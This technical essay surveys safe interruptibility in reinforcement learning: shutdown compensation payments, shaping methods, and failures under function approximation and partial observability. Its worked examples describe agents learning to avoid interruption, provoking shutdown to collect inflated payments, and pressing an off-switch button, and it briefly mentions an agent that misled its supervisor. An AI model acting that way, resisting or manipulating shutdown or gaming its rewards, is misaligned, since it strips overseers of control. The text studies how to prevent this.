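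An agent that chooses its actions from Q̂ needs only the first four steps, because its learning target already includes an estimate of the lost future reward. The last two steps are for agents that learn from the total reward of an episode, such as the evolution strategy that learned to mislead its supervisor. These agents have no bootstrapped target to correct, so the compensation must be added to their reward. A second learner then learns Q̂ from the same experience and uses it to set the compensation.

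If the exploration conditions of the previous section hold, Q̂ converges to Q* and the payments converge to their exact values. But until the paid agent is competent, payments based on V* still reward it for being interrupted. A designer can avoid this by replacing V̂(s′) in the target with Q̂(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the agent's policy, as in Safe Sarsa. A shutdown payment then averages Q̂ over the actions the policy would choose and grows as the agent improves.

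### What a wrong payment is worth to the agent

Suppose the payment for a shutdown in x is too high by ε, and the agent would earn V*(x) if it carried on. If the probability of shutdown on arrival is p, arriving in x is worth

(1 − p)V*(x) + p(V*(x) + ε) = V*(x) + pε.

The true value no longer depends on p, as indifference requires, but the error does. Raising the probability by Δp adds Δp × ε on arrival. Seen from one step earlier, the gain is

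γ Δp ε.

With ε = 2, Δp = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.9. The agent would give up almost 0.9 reward on its way to x to make a shutdown 50 percentage points more likely. If the compensation were too low by 2, the agent would give up the same amount to make a shutdown 50 percentage points less likely.

The formula is exact only if the agent expects no further errors in compensation when it carries on. Suppose the compensation is 2 too high in every state and a shutdown follows one arrival in ten. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the prospect of later overcompensation adds about 0.95 to the value of carrying on. This reduces the gain from provoking a shutdown from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.5 × (2 − 0.95), or about 0.47. An error in one state therefore gives the agent more incentive to provoke a shutdown there than the same error in every state.

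When the learner uses its own estimate as the target, the target for the step into x is r + γV̂(x), whether or not a shutdown follows. If V̂(x) is too high by ε = 2, the apparent value of the step rises by γε = 1.8 at any probability of shutdown. The table shows how much an error of 2 adds to the apparent value of going to x.

| Probability of shutdown in x | Payment added as reward | Learner's own estimate as target |
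|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Reading down a column gives the incentive to influence the operator, which is 0.9 for each half of the probability range when the payment is a reward, and zero when the estimate is the target. The drawback is that the second learner misjudges x even when nobody interrupts. Experience corrects this mistake, because whenever the agent continues from x, the rewards that follow pull V̂(x) back towards its true value. When an agent receives a wrong payment as reward, there is no such mistake to correct, because the payment is part of what the agent earns.

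Errors in the compensation do not always change behaviour. If the compensation for each shutdown is off by at most ε, the value of every action in the compensated task is within γε of Q*. The best action therefore stays best in any state where its Q* value exceeds the next best action's by more than 2γε. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 2, the difference must exceed 3.6.

Unlike compensation for a shutdown, compensation for an override is the difference between two estimates, so an error common to both cancels out. If every entry in the table is too high by 2, the agent receives 2 too much for a shutdown but the right amount for an override. However, the agent can collect compensation for overrides repeatedly, which it cannot do for shutdowns. If it receives 2 too much for each forced step in one state, and can get itself overridden there at every step, it gains 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total.

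A learner with little experience of a state will also, on average, set the compensation for a shutdown there too high, because V̂ is the highest of several uncertain estimates and the highest is more likely to be an overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so V̂ averages 10.5.

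### Where the button never fails

If the operator shuts the agent down every time it reaches state x, no learning rule can find the right compensation for x. Suppose two tasks are identical up to x, but an agent that continued from x would earn 10 in one and nothing in the other. Both tasks produce the same data because the agent never continues past x.

If the operator forces action f on every visit to state s, the learner can estimate only one of the two terms in the compensation. It sees what follows f, so it can estimate Q*(s, f), but it never sees what its own choice would have led to, so it can only guess V*(s).

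Letting the button fail occasionally provides the missing data, but slowly. The more reliable the button is, the more visits the learner needs to estimate the compensation accurately. Suppose the operator lets one visit in a hundred continue, and the returns from x have a standard deviation of 5. After 1,000 visits the learner has ten returns to average, and the typical error of that average is 5/√10, or about 1.6. By the formula above, an agent that can change the probability of shutdown by half can gain 0.7 from an error of that size. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes 2,500 continued visits, or 250,000 visits in all.

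Wrong compensation can also prevent the experience that would correct it. In the earlier example, the robot can earn 8 by an unwatched route or 10 by a watched one. Now the watched route passes through x, where the operator shuts the robot down half the time. V̂(x) starts at 0, without discounting, and the second learner updates it with a learning rate of 0.5 each time the robot passes through x undisturbed.

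| Undisturbed passages so far | V̂(x) | Worth of the watched route to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

The robot prefers the watched route only after it has passed through x undisturbed twice. Until then it takes the other route except when it explores, so the compensation can stay too low for a long time. If the estimate starts at 20, the compensation is too high instead. A robot that can ensure it is shut down in x will do so every time and receive 20. The estimate then never falls, because the robot never passes through x undisturbed.

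It is safer to learn the values in a simulator first. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting training episodes in widely varied states when short episodes would otherwise leave parts of the task unexplored. A designer with a good simulator can apply this to interruptions by starting episodes in x and letting them run without an operator. The compensation would then be as accurate as the simulator, and the real button would not have to fail so often.

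### Methods that learn the shaping reward

Several methods use quantities learned during training to turn an arbitrary bonus into a shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Compensation is also a learned addition to the reward, but these methods would not remove the agent's avoidance of interruption because, like ordinary shaping, they preserve the optimal policies of the interrupted task.

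Harutyunyan and colleagues published the earliest method in 2015. An adviser supplies a bonus for any action in any state. The learner trains a second table, Φ(s, a), on the negative of that bonus and uses Φ as a changing potential. Once the table has settled, Φ(s, a) equals minus the bonus plus the expected value of γΦ(s′, a′). The shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), therefore equals the original bonus on average, even when that bonus changes the best policy.

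The published argument that the method was safe was that shaping shifts each action's value by its initial potential, which the method sets to zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found that this holds only for the first action in a trajectory (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). At step t the shift is −Φ_t(s, a), which differs between actions and can change their ranking. They tested the method on a grid of four cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that gave a reward of 1 for moves away from it. The agent failed to learn the best route, even when it began by exploring half the time.

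To correct the method, the agent adds Φ_t(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it chooses an action. The corrected agent learned the best route despite bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice at all. Steady positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the value added back is more negative than the values used in earlier shaping rewards, and it counts against the recommended action.

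Behboudian and colleagues then proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice in a separate table and uses it when choosing actions, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. PIES sped up learning in a larger grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. The designer chooses how fast the weight falls, and in the four-cell grid the best setting was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice.

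Compensation stops working if its weight is faded out. In the two-state task with interruptions half the time, the agent chooses a only while it receives more than 0.4 of the full compensation for each forced step. Below that weight, the agent would go back to b and avoid the interruptions.

### Bonuses that the agent must repay

Another group of methods gives the agent a bonus and subtracts it later. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) developed these methods in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Their basic method, PBIM, gives the agent its bonuses until the last step of the episode. It then subtracts their whole sum, adjusted for discounting, so the bonuses add nothing to the agent's return. *Generalized reward matching* (GRM) allows other schedules. It must subtract each bonus in full by the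 end of the episode and may not subtract any part of it before the agent receives it. The version they tested subtracts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the last step if that comes first.

In one experiment, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In one setting, an agent without bonuses almost never reached the goal. With ordinary bonuses, it took 60.5 steps on average because it lingered to collect more of them. PBIM, adjusted to subtract the average bonus from each step, reduced this to 51.8 steps, and GRM with a ten-step delay reduced it to 37.1.

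An interruption can cancel the debt. If a shutdown comes before the repayment, and the code doesn't treat the shutdown as the last step, the agent keeps

Σ γ^i F_i × (1 − the share of F_i already repaid),

where F_i is the bonus at step i and the sum runs over the steps so far. Forbes and colleagues derive the same balance in their proof, as the amount the agent still owes, though they do not apply it to interruptions. Take a bonus of 0.1 per step without discounting. An agent shut down after 100 steps keeps 10 under PBIM and 1 under GRM with a delay of ten steps. This is a boundary term again, and it rewards the agent for being stopped.

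With discounting, the penalty that cancels earlier bonuses can become enormous. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested these methods on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes last up to 4,500 steps and rewards are rare. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a first-step bonus at the last step takes a penalty 1/0.99^4500 times as large, a factor of more than 10^19. The PBIM agents received penalties of about that size, settled on standing still and never scored. An agent trained this way would have an overwhelming reason to get itself shut down just before the final step.

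The designer can close this gap in two ways. The code can settle the balance at shutdown, which is equivalent to setting the last potential to zero. Or the learner can bootstrap from the last state, in which case its value estimate has to include the outstanding balance. The second option works only if the learner takes the balance as an input, because the balance can differ between two visits to the same state.

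The compensation must be left out of GRM. It arrives on the last step, and GRM requires all added reward to be cancelled by then, so GRM would cancel the compensation immediately. A designer who wants both exploration bonuses and compensation should apply GRM only to the bonuses, cancel whatever remains of them at the shutdown, and then add the compensation.

### Correcting the payment with a critic

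The *Montezuma's Revenge* paper proposes ADOPS, which adjusts bonuses without requiring later rewards to cancel them. It uses a critic, a network that estimates the values of states and actions, to compare each action with the average under the agent's current policy. If an action is worse than average on the task's own rewards, ADOPS lowers the bonus as needed so that the action is still worse with the bonus included. If the action is at least as good as average, ADOPS raises the bonus as needed to keep it so. Because the bonuses can still depend on the agent's actions, ADOPS allows some that no potential-based method can reproduce.

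In the game, PBIM, GRM and a version of PIES all failed to beat an agent with ordinary exploration bonuses. A variant of ADOPS did beat it (p = 0.038). That variant starts without a correction and phases one in during training, because the critic's early estimates are poor. Phasing in a compensation payment would be a mistake, because a payment of zero has an error of −V*(s) and would first teach the agent to avoid interruption.

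ADOPS can help or harm compensation, depending on how the critic learned its values. In the two-state task with interruptions half the time, a critic trained on the interrupted rewards values a in s₁ at 1.7 and b at 1.8. ADOPS would treat a as the worse action and cut the compensation until b ranked above a again. A critic that leaves interruptions out of its targets values a at 2 and b at 1.9, and ADOPS would then keep a ranked above b even if the compensation were wrong.

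The second arrangement could limit the damage from incorrect compensation if the critic's errors are independent of errors in the compensation, but they usually won't be. The easiest source for the compensation is the critic's own estimate of the state's value, in which case an error that makes the compensation too high also enters the comparison meant to detect it.

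## Where function approximation breaks the guarantees

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. A robot with a camera can encounter far more states than a table could hold, so most practical learners use function approximation, in which a model, often a neural network, computes each estimate from features of the state. The model usually has far fewer adjustable weights than there are states, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

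### What shaping still preserves

Potential-based shaping still preserves the ordering of policies under function approximation. As long as the final potential is zero, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, however the policy is computed. Even if the model can express only some policies, the best of those remains the best after shaping.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested shaping with a neural network as the potential. A small vision language model picked which of two pictures of a robot arm was closer to the goal, and the network learned the potential from these choices. In one test, an artificial labeller with adjustable accuracy replaced the vision language model, and the agent still learned to open a door when every label was wrong. Adding such a network's output directly to the reward, instead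 of using it as a potential, interfered with learning a good policy in three of five tasks.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates is less robust. The designer can add Φ(s) to each entry in a table, but a model needs starting weights that produce the same values, and such weights may not exist. For example, a model that always gives two states the same estimate cannot start at 10 for one and 0 for the other. Even if suitable weights exist, a neural network's response to a correction depends on its current weights, so learners that start from different weights change differently. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against assuming the equivalence for nonlinear models.

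The algebra still works if the designer keeps Φ outside the model and adds it to the model's output as a fixed term. The learner with the added term and the learner with shaping rewards then compute the same error at every update and adjust the same weights by the same amounts.

### Why a constant shift matters

In an endless task, adding the same number to every potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Müller and Kudenko showed in their 2025 experiments that it can still determine whether an agent learns anything in a reasonable time. They added b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every nonterminal state, which adds b to every reward except the last.

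Suppose all estimates start at Q₀ and the task gives a reward r per step. The first update raises an action's estimate only if

r + b + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀.

With b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, the condition reduces to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > 0, so the agent starts to favour actions with positive shaping rewards. For other values of b, it may favour every action it has tried or none of them.

This matters even when the learner stores its estimates in a table. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, Müller and Kudenko set a Q-learner's starting estimates to −1, 0 or 1, with γ = 0.95. The matching shifts are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step. For each starting value, the learner found the shortest route within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift. A designer using a table could change the starting estimates instead, but a network's starting estimates depend on its random weights, and its estimates for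 states it has not visited drift as it learns about others.

They then tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each shift.

| Task | Reward | Potential | Shifts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | +1 per step until failure, for at most 500 steps | higher when the pole is closer to upright | b zero or negative |
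| Mountain Car: rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley | −1 per step until the goal, for at most 200 steps | the car's speed | b = 0 and b = 1, with 1 the better |

In Cart Pole, every positive shift left the agent's performance close to zero. This may be because terminal states must keep a potential of zero. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers the potential of every other state by 100, so the step that ends the episode earns an extra reward of 100. An agent that carried on forever would collect the same discounted total from bonuses of 1 per step, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the shift doesn't change the ranking of policies. But a new learner receives the 100 the first time it drops the pole, and takes much longer to learn the value of the small bonuses. In Mountain Car, the aim is to end the episode, so the same early reward helps.

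The agent also receives this reward at any shutdown that the training code treats as a real ending. A designer who chooses a shift to speed up learning can therefore give an inexperienced agent a strong temporary motive to seek shutdown, or to avoid it if b is negative, even when the designer correctly sets the potential to zero at every shutdown.

### How interruptions leak in through the data

In a table, the frequency of updates doesn't affect the value that an entry moves towards. When several states share an estimate, it does.

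Suppose a delivery robot's trips end either at a loading bay, worth 10, or at a parking bay, worth 0. Its model cannot tell the bays apart and gives both the same estimate, w. If d is the share of updates that come from the loading bay, the learner minimises the average squared error

d(10 − w)² + (1 − d)(0 − w)²,

which is smallest at w = 10d.

Without interference, 50 of every 100 trips go to each bay, so w is 5. At a fork in its route, the robot can head for the loading bay or do a safe job worth 4, and it correctly chooses the loading bay. Then an operator diverts 30 of the 50 loading trips to the parking bay. Only 20% of the updates now come from the loading bay, so w falls to 2 and the robot switches to the safe job, even though neither bay's value has changed and every learning target was correct. A table would still hold 10 for the loading bay and 0 for the parking bay.

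The robot's choice flips once the operator diverts more than 10 of the 50 trips. After that, the robot visits the loading bay only when it explores, so w falls further. The robot appears to have learned to avoid the place where people interrupt it, although its data contain no loss from interruption.

Compensation based on w has errors in both directions.

| Updates from the loading bay | Shared estimate | Robot's choice | Shutdown payment at the loading bay | Shutdown payment at the parking bay |
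|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | loading bay | 2 too low | 8 too high |
| 50% | 5 | loading bay | 5 too low | 5 too high |
| 20% | 2 | safe job | 8 too low | 2 too high |

The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown at the loading bay and to seek it at the parking bay. More data would not remove the errors in the shared estimate, since no single number fits both bays. The estimate would also be wrong without interruptions, but its error would not depend on the operator. Leike and colleagues say the core of the problem is the difference between the data an agent sees after interruptions and the data it would have seen without them. Q-learning's update rule removes the effect of that difference in a table, but it cannot do so in a model that has to compromise between states.

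### Estimates that grow without limit

A shared estimate may also fail to converge when a learner combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, in which states and actions appear in different proportions than the learner's own policy would produce. Bahrpeyma points out that the theory usually cited for shaping with learned values does not cover this combination.

A variant of a standard textbook example shows how interruptions can cause the problem. A model has a single weight w and estimates the value of state s₁ as w and of s₂ as 2w. The agent moves from s₁ to s₂ and from there to the end of the task. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. The learner's two updates are

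- from s₁: w ← w + α(2γw − w)
- from s₂: w ← w + 2α(0 − 2w).

The second update has an extra factor of 2 because the estimate for s₂ changes twice as fast as w. At γ = 0.9, the first update adds 0.8αw and the second subtracts 4αw, so w shrinks towards zero as the agent passes through both states.

If an operator shuts the agent down every time it reaches s₂, and the learner bootstraps from s₂, as it should after an interruption, the second update never happens. With α = 0.1, w then grows by 8% on each visit and reaches about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 visits. If the agent's compensation were based on this estimate, the agent would soon value a shutdown in s₂ above everything else.

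If the button sometimes fails and α is small, w shrinks on average only when the agent continues from s₂ on more than 20% of its arrivals. Orseau and Armstrong require the button to become increasingly reliable, so this share falls towards zero. With a table, this only slows learning, but here it eventually makes the estimates grow without limit. Treating shutdown as the true end of the episode would keep w stable, but would bring back the incentive to avoid it.

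Deep Q-learners usually bootstrap from a target network, an older copy of the network that they refresh at intervals. In this example, this would only slow the growth of w, because w moves towards 1.8 times the copied weight between refreshes. Switching to an on-policy rule such as Safe Sarsa doesn't help either, because an operator's interventions make the data off-policy.

### Methods that adjust the policy directly

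Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. The simplest, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of each action after an episode, according to the return that followed it. The formula applies only when the policy chose every action. Interruptions replace some of the policy's actions, and later interruptions can lower the return that follows an action the policy did choose.

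In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state task, suppose interruptions occur in s₂ half the time and the policy nearly always chooses a. The return after a in s₁ averages about 1.67, and the return after b averages 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.67, or about 1.73. REINFORCE therefore makes b more likely, and the agent drifts towards the state where nobody interrupts it. This happens because REINFORCE learns directly from the later rewards in each return, which Q-learning's target leaves out.

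Interruptions can change which policy a policy-gradient method learns, even if the designer replaces the observed returns with correct advantages and skips the forced steps. These methods sum adjustments to shared weights over all the states the agent visits. If the adjustments from two states move a weight in opposite directions, the state the agent visits more often has more influence, and interruptions can change how often it visits each one.

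### The off-switch experiment of 2017

Leike and colleagues' off-switch task was an early test of these ideas with neural networks. In the task, one cell in a corridor freezes the agent half the time unless the agent first detours to press a button.

The agent has a large incentive to press the button. Episodes last at most 100 steps, each step costs 1 point and the goal is worth 50. If the direct route takes ten steps, a completed episode earns 40 and an interrupted one loses 100, for an average of −30. If the detour to the button takes four extra steps, the agent earns 36 every time it presses the button.

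A2C, which learned to press the button, uses learned values to adjust its policy. Rainbow, which left the button alone, extends DQN. Both used networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. Leike and colleagues ran each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. They scored safety by the reward in uninterrupted episodes, which the detour to the button changed by only 4 points. They call this measure an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, since it fails if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

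"AI Safety Gridworlds" attributes Rainbow's behaviour to off-policy learning, but the behaviour also depended on the set-up. The experiment required changing Rainbow's code to record the executed action instead of the chosen one. In the interruption cell, the agent tries to go left, but the mechanism forces it up, against a wall.

Second, they switched off Rainbow's standard multi-step return, which adds up several observed rewards before bootstrapping. With a three-step return, the agent behaved partly like an on-policy learner and quickly learned to avoid the whisky in another of their tasks. In the off-switch task, such a return would include rewards from later forced actions, so an unmodified Rainbow agent might have learned to press the button too.

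The experiment is weak evidence about function approximation. A grid of at most 100 cells with a button that is either pressed or not has at most 200 states, while the connections between the two hidden layers alone have 10,000 weights. The network could therefore fit almost every state separately, as a table does. Interruptions did change the data. If a completed episode takes ten steps and an interrupted one lasts 100, the agent is stuck in most of the recorded steps. Fitting those steps might have made a network with too few weights less accurate in other states.

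A2C and Rainbow also differ in many ways besides whether they learn on-policy. For the whisky task, Leike and colleagues isolated that difference by running Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule, but they reported no such comparison for the off-switch task.

Q-learning also left the button alone in the 2021 replication in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which used tables with a separate estimate for each combination of position and button state. The replication also added a cell below the interruption cell to hold interrupted agents, so that the chance of interruption depended only on the current state. The result supports the theory for tables but doesn't test what happens when states share an estimate.

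### Old payments in new updates

Deep Q-learners usually keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. If the buffer also stores shaping rewards or compensation, these values become outdated as the estimates used to compute them change.

Suppose there is no discounting, the potential is the current value estimate, and someone shuts the robot down as it steps from s into x. When the buffer stored this transition, the value estimate was 4 for both states, so the shaped reward, including compensation, was 4 − 4 = 0. Both estimates have since risen to 10. The table shows what happens when the learner reuses the transition.

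| Treatment of the stored transition | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Keep both old values | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Update both values | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Keep the old payment for x, update s | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Update the payment for x, keep the old value for s | 10 − 4 = 6 |

If the code mixes old and new values, the shutdown appears to lower or raise the robot's return by 6, although the robot lost nothing. Estimates often start near zero and rise during training, so combining an old reward with new potentials would typically teach the robot to avoid shutdown.

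The same mistake affects ordinary steps. If every estimate rises by 5 and the code updates only the value of the state the agent enters, a stored 20-step path gains 5 for each of its 19 intermediate states. The terms no longer cancel, so longer paths gain more.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mismatch from consistent relabelling, where the code recomputes both terms with the current potential. Relabelling gives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential until the next revision, so the cancellation holds, but the learner's target moves each time the potential changes. Storing both original values preserves the cancellation along the original path, but a batch drawn from the buffer then mixes potentials from different times. Bahrpeyma suggests revising the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, although this wastes experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that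 compares these options.

Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards whenever they retrain their potential function. Bahrpeyma notes that their description does not make clear whether they update both terms.

The simplest solution for compensation is to compute it from the current estimates each time the code uses the transition, rather than storing it. The two estimates in the compensation for an override, V̂(s) − Q̂(s, f), should come from the same version of the model, because otherwise their shared errors don't cancel.

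### Possible repairs

One remedy for the leak through the data is to restore the original proportions with importance weights, which make an update count for more if interruptions have made it rarer. In the loading-bay example, the operator diverts a loading trip with probability 0.6. A trip therefore gets through with probability 0.4, and each one that does gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the 20 remaining loading trips count as 50. Diverted trips get a weight of zero, because the robot's own policy would not have made them. The 50 ordinary parking trips keep a weight of 1, and the shared estimate returns to 5.

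Deleting the diverted trips without reweighting the rest leaves 20 loading trips and 50 parking trips. The estimate is then about 2.9, and the robot still chooses the safe job. Deletion can work for tables because their estimates do not depend on these proportions.

Importance weights become impractical over long tasks because they multiply. If each decision that passes without an interruption contributes a weight of 2.5, a trajectory with ten of them has a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, so a few rare trajectories dominate the estimate. The calculation also requires the probability of each interruption, which is hard to estimate when a person decides whether to interrupt. If the operator always intervenes, there is no uninterrupted trajectory to reweight.

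A policy-gradient agent can compute its advantages from a critic trained on the targets of Q-learning or Safe Sarsa, which keeps the reward lost to later interruptions out of the policy update. But the critic is still fitted to the interrupted data, so its estimates depend on where the operator sends the agent. Training a separate critic on the forced steps has the same effect on the main critic as deleting those steps from its data.

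Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose changing the data instead. When an operator takes over, the agent continues in a simulation and receives reward as if nobody had interrupted it. They also consider switching off learning during the interruption, but note that this still limits the agent's total reward if it amounts to ending the episode. In the example, the 30 diverted trips would finish at a simulated loading bay, which restores the equal split if the learner ignores what the real robot does meanwhile. The result depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces what would have happened without the interruption.

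A good potential can also reduce the leak, because the model only has to learn the difference between the true value and the potential. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 8 at the loading bay and 1 at the parking bay, leaving differences of 2 and −1. If 20% of updates come from the loading bay, the weighted average of these differences is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. Adding this to the potentials gives estimates of 7.6 and 0.6.

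| Treatment | Trips the learner counts (loading, parking) | Estimate for the loading bay | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 80 | 2 | safe job |
| Delete diverted trips | 20, 50 | 2.9 | safe job |
| Importance weights | 50, 50 | 5 | loading bay |
| Finish diverted trips in a simulation | 50, 50 | 5 | loading bay |
| Potentials of 8 and 1 | 20, 80 | 7.6 | loading bay |

With these potentials, the operator's interventions can move an estimate by at most 3, the gap between the two differences, compared with 10 without shaping. The potential must come from a source that distinguishes the bays, such as a map. A bad potential makes the leak worse. If the designer confuses the bays and sets Φ to 0 at the loading bay and 10 at the parking bay, the differences are 10 and −10, and interventions can move an estimate by up to 20. Shaping still preserves the optimal policies in theory, but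 the robot now values the loading bay at 0 even without interruptions, so it takes the safe job.

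## Where partial observability breaks the guarantees

The delivery robot confused its two bays because its model was too simple, and a better model could have distinguished them. But no model can distinguish two situations that look identical to the agent's sensors. This matters for interruption because people often stop a machine when they see something its sensors can't detect.

### Observations, histories and beliefs

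The standard model of a task with hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of seeing the state. Several states may produce the same observation, so the best action can depend on the whole history of observations and actions.

Histories get longer with every step. The agent can summarise its history in a belief, which gives each state the probability that it is the true one. After taking action a and observing o, an agent with belief b moves to the belief

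b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum runs over the possible previous states, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that the belief keeps all the information from the history that optimal control requires. A POMDP is therefore also an MDP whose states are histories or beliefs, and we can write V*(h) for the best expected return after history h.

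### Shaping by what the agent knows

Potential-based shaping still works after this change. Each history h has a potential Φ(h), and each step from h to h′ has γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) added to its reward. The terms cancel as before, because the history that ends one step begins the next. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to prove that the best action stays the same. Their potential grows with the number of subgoals the agent has reached, which cannot be determined from its current position alone.

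Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, derive the same result for beliefs. Their agent is a model insect searching an 81-by-41 grid for the source of a smell. At each step it either detects the smell or doesn't, and its belief is a map of where the source might be. Adding a function of the belief to the value of every action leaves the best action unchanged, and Bellman's equation then gives the matching shaping reward, γE[Φ(b′)] − Φ(b). (The signs in their appendix are inconsistent; this form agrees with the 1999 theorem.) Using a distance-based potential averaged over the belief, they found better search policies than they could without shaping. On grids of about 100 points, however, shaping was unnecessary and even counterproductive. They also warn against rewarding the insect for each detection, because that reward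 isn't potential-based and the insect would no longer minimise its search time.

Bahrpeyma classifies a fixed potential over beliefs as ordinary static shaping on a larger set of states. The potential function stays the same even though the belief changes at every step, so it avoids the problems of potentials that change during training.

Belief potentials can also help an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. Eck, Soh and colleagues tested this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), using a task where a robot earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. Without shaping, a short-sighted planner took the certain 10 for leaving as soon as it could. With a potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving, the planner earned much more of the original reward.

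The improvement comes from the boundary term γ^H Φ(b_H), which remains in the planner's total because a planner that looks H steps ahead adds up only H shaped rewards. Here the term serves as an estimate of the rewards beyond the planner's horizon, although *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes it as a bias.

Compensation for a shutdown is the same kind of estimate. The earlier derivation still works with histories in place of states, so a payment of V*(h) after history h makes the agent indifferent. But the probability of a shutdown must depend only on what the agent has observed, and the payment must reflect the agent's knowledge, not the trainer's.

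### Paying for knowledge the agent lacks

Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors. The agent can open only one door and doesn't know which is right, so continuing is worth 0.5. The trainer can see the prize. An agent that knew the true state would always collect it, so V* of the true state is 1, and the trainer gives the agent a reward of 1 when it is interrupted. The agent therefore gains 0.5 from an interruption and would give up almost that much to cause one.

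A compensatory reward of this kind is never too low on average, because knowing the state can't reduce the best achievable return. It is too high whenever that knowledge would have helped, which gives the agent a reason to seek interruption.

The insect's search shows how large the error can be. In one test, the insect starts 49 steps from the source and receives a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.98. If it knew where the source was, its return would be 0.98⁴⁸, or about 0.38. The best policy that Heinonen and colleagues found takes 39 extra steps on average, and a run with 39 extra steps returns about 0.17.

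A policy called QMDP, which averages each action's full-information value over the belief and picks the action with the highest average, needed 98 extra steps in the same test. QMDP values actions as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. At the two doors, with γ = 0.99, it would value opening a door at 0.5 and waiting one step at 0.99, so it would wait forever.

Even a compensatory reward that accounts for what the agent can't observe can fail to make it indifferent to interruption if the agent has the wrong model of the task. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that indifference methods must use the agent's own estimated probabilities where these differ from the true ones. An agent that wrongly gives the left door a 90% chance expects 0.9 from continuing, so it will resist an interruption that gives it 0.5, even though 0.5 is the true expected reward from continuing.

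### Critics that see the hidden state

A simulator contains the true state, and a critic that sees it can often learn values faster than one that sees only observations. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so many robotics projects give the critic the state during training and the policy only observations. Such a critic is also a convenient source of compensation.

Baisero and Amato show that a critic given only the state is generally biased. The state determines how the environment will behave, but the agent's behaviour depends on its history. Suppose a note in the hallway shows which door hides the prize. At the doors, an agent that has read the note can expect a return of 1 and an agent that hasn't can expect 0.5, although the state may be the same. If half the agents in training read the note, a state-only critic learns a value of 0.75 for both. Even that average may not be fixed,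 because the share of agents that have read the note can vary with the time step and the policy.

Their remedy is a critic that takes both the history h and the state s as input. It estimates V^π(h, s), the return that the agent's own policy π would earn from that state after that history. They prove that averaging these values over the states the agent considers possible gives exactly V^π(h). If an agent that hasn't read the note would open the left door, the critic's estimate is 1 when the prize is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, which averages 0.5.

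| Basis of the payment | Agent that skipped the note | Agent that read it |
|---|---|---|
| What continuing is worth | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best value with full information | 1 | 1 |
| State-only critic | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| History-and-state critic, on average | 0.5 | 1 |

The state-only critic would make the uninformed agent seek interruption and the informed agent avoid it. The full-information reward gives an agent that expects an interruption no reason to read the note, since it gets 1 either way. A trainer can therefore safely use the hidden state only to work out what reward this particular agent would have received.

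The bias also affects ordinary training. Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks that require the agent to gather or remember information, running each setting 20 times. The state-only critic was competitive in just one task. In two others, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell, and only agents trained with the critic that takes both inputs solved them.

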